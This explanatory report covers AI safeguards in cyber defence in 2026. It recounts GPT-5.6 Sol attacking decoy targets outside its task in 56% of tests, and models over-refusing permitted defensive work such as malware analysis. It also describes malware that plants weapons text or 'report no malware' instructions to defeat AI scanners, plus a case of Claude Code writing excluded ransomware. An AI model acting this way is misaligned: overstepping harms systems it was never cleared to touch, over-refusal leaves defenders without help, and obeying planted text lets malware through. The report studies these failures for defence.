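Another OpenAI test suggests that accidents like this one can be prevented without hindering defenders much. The company set up decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both ran without active cyber safeguards, so the difference came from the models. A model that stays within its task can still write an exploit or read an attack log for a defender, but it may do the same for a criminal, so training models to stay on task does not replace safeguards against misuse.

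### Keeping a model in reserve

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before an incident. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical in an interview with Forlini, saying that responders can't have their tools refusing to examine hostile code or "getting your account flagged" during an incident. A team whose account is flagged could also lose access to the model for every other task.

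Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. With a hosted model, a victim trying to contain a leak has to send some of the leaked material to another company.

Other security specialists gave similar advice. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for heads of security, summarises its position as "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". Asking a provider for special permission takes time that a victim may not have. In another article, SANS says hosted models are usually the best available, but a local one sometimes makes more sense.

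Testing matters because an attack by AI agents leaves confusing evidence. Lee describes logs full of the agents' commentary and of benchmark code that looked like real malware. A weak model might believe the commentary and mistake the benchmark code for malware. GLM-5.2 seems to have been good enough, since Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had also traced. But nobody has published a comparison with what Opus or Fable would have found.

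Hugging Face was unusually well placed to follow its own advice. It works with open models every day and has the chips and staff to run them. Few hospitals or town councils could set up a model as large as GLM-5.2 during an attack.

A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be enough for a smaller company. Another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop computers, can run GLM-5.2. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit on four only in a more compressed form than the version CAISI tested. Neither reader offered test results.

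Four days after the disclosure, Hugging Face staff published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to help companies host an open model for cyber defence. Such guides reduce the expertise a company needs, but the company still has to buy or rent the hardware and keep the model ready for an emergency that may never come. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this advice, because its business depends on people using open models.

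Most victims would therefore probably lose more time than Hugging Face did if a hosted model refused them. But many would not have been using their own AI agents to analyse thousands of attack commands. A small company usually calls in a specialist incident response firm, which can keep one tested model ready for all its clients. For those victims, the time lost to a refusal depends mainly on whether the firm has done so.

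One case also cannot show how often models refuse to help responders. Hugging Face published its experience in detail, but a company that got the help it asked for would have had little reason to write about it. Other companies may have met the same refusals and not reported them, because doing so would have meant admitting to a break-in.

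## Malware that makes AI analysis tools refuse

The attack commands in Hugging Face's logs triggered the hosted models' safeguards by accident, but other attackers have tried to trigger safeguards deliberately. Their malicious files include text that a model is likely to refuse to process, so that an AI tool checking the file stops before it reports the malware.

An error rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't reflect this harm. Suppose a company scans 10,000 files a day, ten of them malicious, with a model whose classifier wrongly blocks the analysis of one file in 1,000. If the errors are random, the classifier blocks the analysis of about ten harmless files a day and one malicious file every 100 days. If the attackers all add text that reliably triggers the classifier, it blocks the analysis of all ten malicious files every day. The overall error rate only doubles, to two in 1,000,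 but all the new errors are on the files the company most needs to check.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that an attacker could make safeguards block a user's legitimate requests. The attacker had to tamper with the user's prompts or with a model's training, and users could remove the planted prompts by inspecting their own software and configuration files. Malware analysts are more exposed because their work involves giving untrusted files to the model.

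### What attackers have tried

In August 2026, the security company ESET announced that it had found such text in a script used by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the attackers had added a comment, which is text that a computer ignores when it runs a program. The comment contained a request for help with a weapon, which models usually decline. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

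The group usually targets transport and energy organisations and passes its access on to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. ESET gives no figure for how often the comment stopped a scanner, so the discovery is good evidence of the attackers' intent but doesn't show whether the comment worked.

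The same idea had appeared in June in Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through packages of ready-made code that programmers download. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a package that opened with text resembling secret weapons documents, followed by the disguised malware. Cohen works for JFrog, which sells tools for checking software.

Other attackers have tried to get a false verdict instead of a refusal. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way* describes an early sample that contained instructions for any AI reading it to report that it had found no malware. An AI analysis system still detected the malware when researchers at the security company Check Point tested it. In June 2026, attackers put similar instructions into 19 Python packages, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*. ESET also mentions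 a package padded with tens of thousands of copies of one phrase, apparently to use up a model's text limit.

These methods may spread quickly. Zscaler, which also sells security products, notes that someone published the worm's source code in May and advises organisations to assume that others are already using the campaign's techniques.

### Which tools stopped

The best evidence on whether the trick works comes from Cohen, who gave the same Shai-Hulud file to several models in the ways people normally use them.

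| Model | How Cohen used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chatbot, direct programming access and coding agent | Blocked in every case |
| Gemini | Direct programming access | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen | Normal use | Found the malware and the planted text |

Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a separate safety layer screened the analysis, and little on how capable the model was. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, before the safety layer replaced its answer with a refusal.

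That explanation fits Claude and Gemini, but ChatGPT also has safeguards against weapons requests, and they did not stop the analysis. A safeguard can therefore refuse a forbidden request from a user and still let the model examine a file that contains one. But Cohen tested only one file, and an attacker could revise the text until it stopped a particular product. Providers also adjust their classifiers often, so the table may already be out of date.

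Tests of the models' own refusals gave different results. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), researchers added various kinds of text to code and asked Claude Opus 4.6 what the code did. Text with no function in the program, including weapons material, had no effect in any of seven tests, because the model recognised it as irrelevant or manipulative. When they added readable functions that worked like real malware, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused in all 11 runs, but in one test with heavily disguised code, Opus analysed the malware in full.

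These samples are small, but they suggest that a model's judgement and a separate classifier can respond to different things. They also suggest that some malware could trigger a refusal without planted text, because the model detects what the malware does.

Small open-weight models can refuse in response to planted text even without a separate classifier. *Acoda* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models of about 7 billion parameters analysed ten altered code samples three times each. Each model refused in some of its 30 answers, but in fewer than half. That would be unreliable for an attacker who needs to get one particular file past a scanner, but it might be enough for someone distributing hundreds of packages.

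### How a refusal becomes a clean result

A simple AI scanner sends the model a single piece of text containing the scanner's instructions followed by the file's contents. Language models cannot reliably tell the two apart, and neither can a classifier that reads the whole input. The classifier may detect a request for help with a weapon without taking into account that the request came from the file's author and that the scanner's operator only wants to know whether the file is safe.

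A refusal lets malware through only if the scanner treats the missing answer as a sign that the file is safe. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined the code of 12 open-source tools that use language models to look for software flaws, and found that three do something very similar. These tools require the model's answer to be in a fixed format and treat any other reply as "no finding". One accepts a warning only if the reply begins with the word "TRUE". A refusal would hardly ever fit the format, so the user would see the same result as for safe code.

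Evron maintains two of the 12 tools and did not choose the set to represent the whole market, so the result does not show that a quarter of all scanners have this fault. The tools also look for accidental flaws, not malware, but a malware scanner with the same design would clear every file that the model refused to read.

If the planted text comes at the start of a file, an AI agent that reads the file in order may stop before it reaches any real code. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes the trick as practical against simple systems that give the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Older methods, such as searching for known patterns of code or watching what a program does when it runs, still work because they don't depend on the model's answer.

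### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to treat a refusal as a warning sign. Zscaler advises that when a model refuses to analyze a file, the scanning tool should send the file for further checks and never clear it. Cohen likewise recommends sending it to conventional analysis, to a sandbox (an isolated computer on which the program can run safely) or to a person.

In the example of 10,000 files, this means examining 20 refused files a day, half of them malicious. At 15 minutes each, the work takes five hours. But if the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless file in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the number of refused files rises to 110 and the work to more than 27 hours. How much work this remedy requires therefore depends on the rate of ordinary false positives, and a company with too few analysts may be tempted to let refused files through.

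Attackers could exploit that by publishing many harmless packages that contain triggering text. ESET warns of a related tactic, in which attackers push AI agents towards actions that need human review to cause delays. Companies can reduce the burden by rejecting, without further study, any unfamiliar package that contains such text, since ordinary software has little reason to include it. Cohen also regards an attempt to manipulate the scanner as evidence against the file. Some legitimate files do contain such text, such as test files for AI safety tools, so a company that makes those tools would need a less strict rule.

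A second remedy is to keep the file separate from the scanner's instructions. The tool can mark where the file begins and ends, and tell the model to treat everything inside as material to examine. Evron found that most of the 12 tools do not separate the two. OpenAI's Codex Security separates them with a standing rule, and raptor, one of the tools Evron maintains, puts untrusted text inside marked boundaries. Raptor also reopens a finding if text in the code seems to have led the model to dismiss it.

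Marking the file can help the model interpret it correctly, but may not affect a separate classifier that evaluates the whole input. To avoid triggering that classifier, the tool would have to leave out the text that sets it off. *ALIBI* (2026) recommends that tools separate text the attacker controls from facts that ordinary software has verified, such as which functions a program uses. A tool could then send only those facts to the model at first. The model would miss some clues, since comments and messages inside malware can help an analyst understand it.

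A scanner can also send a refused file to a second model. Cohen's results suggest that the second model should come from a different provider, because every way of using Claude led to the same block. An open-weight model on the company's own machines, like the one Hugging Face used, doesn't pass files through a provider's classifier. The second model processes only the refused files, so it can be slower or more expensive per file than the first.

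But a model that answers can still be wrong. *ALIBI* tested models on malware containing an innocent explanation for its suspicious features, in text the program never runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 85.7% of the samples harmless. GPT-5.5 Pro tended to downgrade its verdict to "suspicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 also rated the threat as less severe. When the researchers instructed the model to distrust such explanations, it still judged 42.9% of the samples harmless. A second model therefore protects a company against refusals but not against every kind of planted text.

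For this reason, ESET's main advice is not to rely on AI alone. Juraj Janosik, its head of AI, told Help Net Security that companies should combine it with behavioural analysis, sandboxes, reputation checks and human expertise, and that some of these are cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells products that combine such methods, but Cohen's example supports it. The Shai-Hulud package supposedly contained only descriptions of data types, yet it ran code when installed, and a simple rule could have flagged that without using an AI model.

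### Refusals as clues for defenders

A refusal may also help a defender find a weakness. In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* introduced "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", the idea that a model's safeguard against helping attackers can point defenders to a problem to investigate. CrowdStrike, like ESET, sells security products and benefits when customers worry about new kinds of attack or want help interpreting AI results.

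Refusals can help engineers choose which code to check first only if models refuse more often when code contains a serious flaw than when it doesn't. Suppose a company has 1,000 pieces of code, 50 of which contain a serious flaw. If a model refuses to analyse 60% of the flawed pieces and 10% of the others, it refuses 125 pieces, of which 30 are flawed. Engineers who start with those 125 will find a flaw in about one piece in four, compared with one in 20 if they choose at random. But if the model refuses 50% of the sound code, it refuses 505 pieces in total and only about one in 17 is flawed, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

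The timing of a refusal affects how much it reveals about the code. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, most of GPT-6 Astra's blocks were immediate, so they probably reflected the request more than anything in the code. A later block, as with Claude Opus 4.8, could mean that the classifier reacted to something the model had found. But all the software tested was vulnerable, so the results cannot show how often these models would refuse to examine code without vulnerabilities.

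Refusals can also change for reasons unrelated to the code. oracore.dev's *Project Glasswing shows Mythos can chain bugs* reports that when the internet company Cloudflare used Mythos Preview, the model refused to look for flaws in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, though the code was the same. A defender would need to repeat the request several times, and try it on code known to be sound, before drawing strong conclusions from a refusal.

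Attackers can use the same signal. If a classifier lets a model examine ordinary code but blocks it once it finds a dangerous flaw, an attacker can infer from the block that the code probably contains one. The attacker still has to locate the flaw, perhaps with an open-weight model, but knows which code to search. A provider can hide this signal by blocking whole categories of request before the model sees the code, but that produces more false positives.

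### Safeguards or badly built tools

When a scanner clears a file because a model refused to read it, the scanner is at fault. Engineers have long followed the rule that a security check should not report a failure as a pass, a principle Evron traces to work from 1975. Tool builders can often easily recognise refusals, since Anthropic, for example, labels them.

The lost analysis counts against the safeguard, and even a well-built tool needs a second check. Tool builders can't fully solve the problem because they don't control the provider's classifier. The provider could set the classifier to ignore anything marked as a file under inspection, but people seeking forbidden help would then put their requests in files. To separate those requests from genuine file analysis, the classifier has to assess whether the model's answer would help someone build a weapon or would only describe the file's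 contents. ChatGPT's result in Cohen's test suggests that a provider can do this at least some of the time.

The planted text in both GuardBreaker and Cohen's sample was about weapons, not hacking, so looser cyber safeguards would not have prevented those refusals. The two cases are weak evidence against cyber safeguards specifically. The experiments with working malware functions are more relevant, because the models there refused because of what the code did. A provider that loosened only its cyber safeguards for trusted defenders might reduce refusals caused by the code itself, but a comment about weapons could still stop those defenders' scanners.

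## Verified access for security professionals at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosen their safeguards only for verified security professionals, aiming to unblock defenders without helping attackers. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and Anthropic followed with the Cyber Verification Program in April.

### What identity adds

A typed claim of authorisation is weak evidence, but a passport, a business registration or a public record of reported security flaws is harder to fake. With that information, a provider can help one user and refuse another, even if both send the same request.

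The earlier worked example shows how much verified access could help. A provider receives one million security requests, 1,000 of them malicious, and blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 5% of the rest. Suppose 400,000 of these requests come from verified accounts, and only ten of those are malicious, sent by people who lied in an application or stole an account.

| Who gets looser safeguards | False blocks removed | Extra malicious requests let through | False blocks removed per extra malicious request |
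|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49,950 | 950 | 53 |
| Verified defenders only | About 20,000 | About 10 | About 2,100 |

Loosening the safeguards only for verified defenders is about 40 times more efficient by this measure. But if verified users' requests were malicious as often as everyone else's, the ratio would fall back to 53. A malicious request from a verified account could also do more damage, because the model gives that account more help. 60% of the false blocks would remain because they affect defenders outside the programme.

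Verification also makes bans harder to evade, because a banned attacker who wants a second verified account needs another person's documents. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify each customer, learn the customer's normal activity, and examine high-risk customers more closely. US law made banks liable for what criminal customers did with their money. Helton finds it unclear whether Anthropic is acting out of concern for safety or to protect itself from lawsuits over AI-assisted attacks.

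### OpenAI's programme before Astra

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and acknowledged at the time that earlier restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work". Individuals verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes (Willison, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Companies apply through their OpenAI account representative (SecureWorld, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, 2026).

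In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to a smaller, more closely vetted group. The company promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

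Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants. Eight are banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and the other nine are technology or security companies. Many people depend on the systems these organisations protect, but the organisations are among those best able to manage without special access. OpenAI acknowledged that many organisations have no security team on call around the clock. It offered $10 million in credits for its models, and the first grants went to four security companies.

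In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how different versions of the model answered the same request. The user asked for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites.

- Default GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat as a possible security risk or declined to write the exploit. When it declined, it offered safer help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions.
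- GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and the documentation.

The user then asked for a test of the exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, carried out the attack on a test service.

In the comparison, the same request got a different answer depending on who the user was. However, OpenAI chose the example, and one request cannot show how often trusted users get what they need. The flaw had also been public for five months, so an attacker could probably have found elsewhere most of what the default block withheld. In the live test, OpenAI had checked the user but had to trust them about the target server. GPT-5.5-Cyber's published answer contains no question about who owned it.

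In August, OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for ordinary defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and exploit development. Red came with GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model that answered 95% of OpenAI's advanced requests. OpenAI reported that the previous model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had answered only 57.3%. Even the most closely vetted customers had therefore been using a model that failed on more than two in five such requests. OpenAI said security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

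One of OpenAI's examples shows how much the Red tier depends on good vetting. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided a requested tool that reads a browser's saved login data on a Mac without triggering the usual permission prompt. A criminal could steal login data with the same tool a hired tester might use to show a client what an intruder could take.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak tiers

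In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published with the model in September, the company confirmed that the standard version can review and patch code but will refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of defensive tasks that Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed with and without Daybreak Blue:

| Task | Sol, default | Sol with Blue | Astra, default | Astra with Blue |
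|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (authorised attacks to test defences) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching flaws.

These figures are the best published measure of how much defensive work Astra's default safeguards prevent. Astra completed 92% of the exploit-writing tasks once OpenAI loosened the safeguards, so the safeguards account for nearly all of the default version's failures. However, OpenAI chose the tasks, and the results do not show how often defenders need this kind of help.

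Blue still leaves most of the advanced work blocked. Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests, the kind GPT-5.6-Cyber usually answers. OpenAI deliberately reserves such work for the Red tier.

According to the system card, the jailbreak test in which Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests used prompts that other AI models wrote specifically to defeat OpenAI's models, and OpenAI ran it without its classifiers. Ordinary harmful requests would therefore probably succeed much less than 8.5% of the time against the full system. Four outside companies tested that system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

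None of these tests measures what an attacker could do with a stolen Blue account. The 92% is a rough indication, because the model would write exploits as readily for the thief as for the account's owner.

The results for Astra with Blue also describe a combination that Blue customers still cannot use. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that full access at launch went to a small group of testers responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI declined to name the others. It planned to extend access to Blue customers afterwards, but in November it still listed Astra, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as having standard safeguards under Blue. Only Red customers get fewer refusals on these models.

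A Blue customer must therefore choose between the newest models, which have strict safeguards, and an older model with looser safeguards, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue customers looser safeguards on Astra. Until it does, most verified defenders lack the help that OpenAI's own tests show Astra can give them.

### The Claude Code blocks of April 2026

Anthropic's programme began while users of Claude Code were complaining about new blocks. On 6 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that people who develop exploits and analyse vulnerabilities could no longer do tasks that had worked a few days earlier. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with new real-time classifiers for hacking requests.

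Some blocks stopped defensive work. AppSec Santa (2026) describes an attempt to analyse a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that stole login credentials from Claude Code users. Claude Code refused to explain which files the worm searched and where it sent the stolen data. The refusal included a link to the Cyber Verification Program.

Other blocks affected work with little or no connection to hacking. Helton, who does red-team work, was blocked when asking about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Intruders can misuse these scripts, which may explain the block, but answering a question about documented settings would help an attacker very little. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user reported blocks on requests as simple as changing a setting from "true" to "false", though something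 in the surrounding files may have caused them.

In April, users posted more than 30 complaints about such blocks to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to SC Media's summary of an article in The Register. Some complaints concerned blocks on teaching material for cybersecurity courses and on prompts written in Russian. The count is a poor measure of how common the problem was, because most people who meet a block don't file a public report. But the number had risen sharply since October 2025, and the examples show that the classifiers were catching people who had no reason to think they needed verification.

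### The Cyber Verification Program

At first, the programme had a single level of access, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It allowed dual-use work such as exploit development, but not ransomware or mass data theft. In October, Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers and added the Mythos models.

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, security monitoring, and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software, and the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for this tier.

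Defense Access includes work that Anthropic's July guide to Fable 5 had already classified as benign. Anthropic advises people whose security work Claude blocks to apply for verification. The tier therefore partly compensates for classifiers that don't follow Anthropic's policy, and defenders have to do the extra work of applying.

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier:

- destroying data or devices on a large scale
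- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that nobody can use it
- causing physical damage
- extortion
- interfering with elections
- any request with a stated malicious purpose

Anthropic expects to make mistakes both in choosing members and in blocking their work. In July, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* offered a form for reporting mistaken blocks and appealing rejections. Rejected applicants can also reapply after seven days. Before reporting a block, users should check that they have signed in to the approved organisation and that the programme allows the task. Reports may improve the classifiers later, but Anthropic did not promise a response time, so the form is unlikely to help someone with an intruder in their network.

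### The programmes compared

This table shows how the two programmes worked in late 2026:

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Blue: adults on a paid plan, and organisations. Red: organisations only | Defense: individuals and organisations on a paid plan. Other tiers: organisations only |
| Evidence required | Individuals: identity check and a physical security key. Organisations: details of their security work and capabilities, with stronger checks for Red | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work. Organisations must also confirm their security controls. Higher tiers: proof of expertise and authority to test |
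| Waiting time | No stated target | Defense: two days. Red Team: two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand. Specialized: no target |
| What opens up | Blue: fewer refusals of defensive work on some older models. Red: penetration testing, exploit development, special cyber models, and fewer refusals on Astra | Defense: incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws. Red Team: penetration testing and exploits. Specialized: tests of critical systems |
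| Monitoring | Continues after approval | Anthropic keeps data so that it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations |
| Numbers admitted | In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Only limits per organisation: none by default for Defense, 75 people for Red Team, 25 for Specialized |

Anthropic is more specific about what applicants must prove and how long they should wait. OpenAI seems to offer individuals somewhat more, because Blue allows proof-of-concept exploits on older models, while Anthropic puts exploit development in a tier that individuals can't join. The line between checking a flaw and developing an exploit is not always clear, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

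Anthropic's waiting times also show how demand can slow such a programme. In July, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within two business days. When it introduced the three tiers in October, it raised the target to seven. It later returned to two days for Defense Access but set a two-week target for Red Team Access, which it is currently missing.

### Defenders who cannot get verified

Independent researchers can join only the lower tier at either company. OpenAI has admitted some individuals to Red as exceptions, but doesn't let others apply. A penetration tester who works alone would have to apply to Anthropic as a business. The business could qualify with a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a report, contract or client reference from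 the past year.

These rules are hardest on newcomers, because researchers can earn public credit by finding flaws, but those who already have it get better tools for finding them. Anyone can still use Anthropic's public models to look for flaws in their own source code, and individuals can get Defense Access.

Some applicants cannot fix the reason for their rejection. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI restricts access in what it calls "high-risk jurisdictions". A hospital in such a country may be unable to get access even if it has an ordinary security team and a serious need for help.

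There are good reasons for this caution. A government that can order a company to share its account could get the model's help without applying. State groups also do some of the most serious damage, so one mistaken approval could do more harm than many correct ones do good. But the people who lose access are often targets of these groups. Neither company has published how many applicants it rejects or where they are.

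OpenAI's current criteria are also less objective than those it promised in April. Besides identity and risk, the company considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This favors large security companies, which can easily show that their work protects many others, over a town council that only wants to protect its own computers.

Security firms that work for clients face another obstacle. Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so an incident response firm needs a second approval, which takes about a week, to work for customers. OpenAI lets members test other people's systems with explicit permission, but they cannot use Daybreak in products or services for customers. It directs companies that want to do this to a separate partner programme.

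These delays matter because many small organisations rely on outside firms in an emergency. Even the two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so organisations have to apply before they know they will need access.

Both companies say they want to include more defenders. Anthropic admits individuals and open-source developers to Defense Access, and says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad to its highest tier. It also created a $35 million fund of usage credits, partly to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits do not help defenders who cannot pass the access checks.

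Small organisations may do better to let verified companies do the work. In Anthropic's "managed services", a verified firm's staff use Claude and give the client only a finished report or repaired code. Anthropic has also begun accepting applications for defensive products whose users cannot give the model instructions or see its raw answers. Either way, the client needs no verification of its own, though it has to pay the firm or buy the product.

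### Approved users who still meet blocks

Approved users can still encounter false positives. Some of the April complaints came from Claude users who said the service ignored their approved exemptions when they used the API, which connects other software directly to Claude. Anthropic warns members that its classifiers may block work their tier allows. OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even in Red, and asks members to contact support if a safeguard blocks clearly defensive work.

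Some of these blocks probably come from confusing account settings. Anthropic's approval covers only one organisation, and a company's Claude and Claude Console accounts count as separate organisations, so a team approved on one account can still face the usual blocks on the other. On most products, an administrator must also switch on access for particular users or projects. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and with some models, members must turn it on for each request.

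These settings limit looser safeguards to the staff and software that need them, but a mistake can cut off access in an emergency. In Anthropic's Red Team tier, for example, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 people. If an organisation using Claude Console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

### Stolen, borrowed and dishonest accounts

A verified account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one, and criminals can already sell it on the market for stolen access. OpenAI lists "compromised trusted identities" among the threats it prepared for with Astra. It requires individual members to use a physical security key and turns off sign-in by password, email or text message for them. This makes it much harder to steal an account with a fake login page, but an intruder who controls a defender's computer may be able to use the account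 after the defender has signed in.

Anthropic restricts API keys, which attackers stole in several of the 2026 cases. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will allow no API keys. The two higher tiers already require organisations to turn API keys off. In one of the earlier cases, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have stopped them within a week, unless they could also steal the replacement.

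Lending access is harder to prevent because a member can enter someone else's request. Both companies forbid it and can look for unusual activity, but misuse is hard to spot when a penetration tester's normal work already resembles an attack. Anthropic's Team plan adds to the risk by giving Defense Access to every user, including those with no security duties.

A dishonest applicant may also pass the checks. Helton received approval within a few days in April and described the vetting as not "exactly robust". Anthropic's current rules are stricter, especially for Red Team Access, which requires background checks and company-controlled devices. But applicant organisations vouch for many of these controls themselves. A well-funded group could register a company, hire certified testers and wait a year, although this would leave records that investigators could later use.

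### Evidence of benefit and abuse

The strongest evidence that verified access reduces friction is OpenAI's own test, in which Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion of proof-of-concept tasks from 5% to 90%. Blue customers can use the combination tested. The test covers only what happens after approval and successful setup, so it leaves out the time spent applying and the defenders who never get access.

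Customers' accounts are weaker evidence. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. Atkinson credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. SpecterOps was one of the programme's first participants, and OpenAI published the statement to promote the model. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, which sells security software, told SecurityBrief that Anthropic's programme lets ArmorCode's teams analyse attacks as deeply as an adversary would. Lambert gave no measurements and was promoting the company's product.

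In August, six months after OpenAI's programme began, Axios reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Axios did not separate verified users from others, so the programmes may have worked well for their members but reached too few people. The companies could clarify this by publishing how often they blocked the same users before and after approval, and how many applicants they turned away.

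There is also little evidence of abuse. There is no well-documented case of an attacker using a verified account, but outsiders would struggle to discover one. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, but the report covered cases only up to August, before the October expansion gave many more people access.

Helton's experience does show that approval could unlock more than Anthropic intended. The approval covered dual-use work and explicitly excluded ransomware, yet Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, then wrote ransomware at Helton's request. The safeguards did not enforce the exclusion in this case, so it depended on Helton's honesty. One demonstration does not establish that the ransomware would have worked or that the same request would succeed today.
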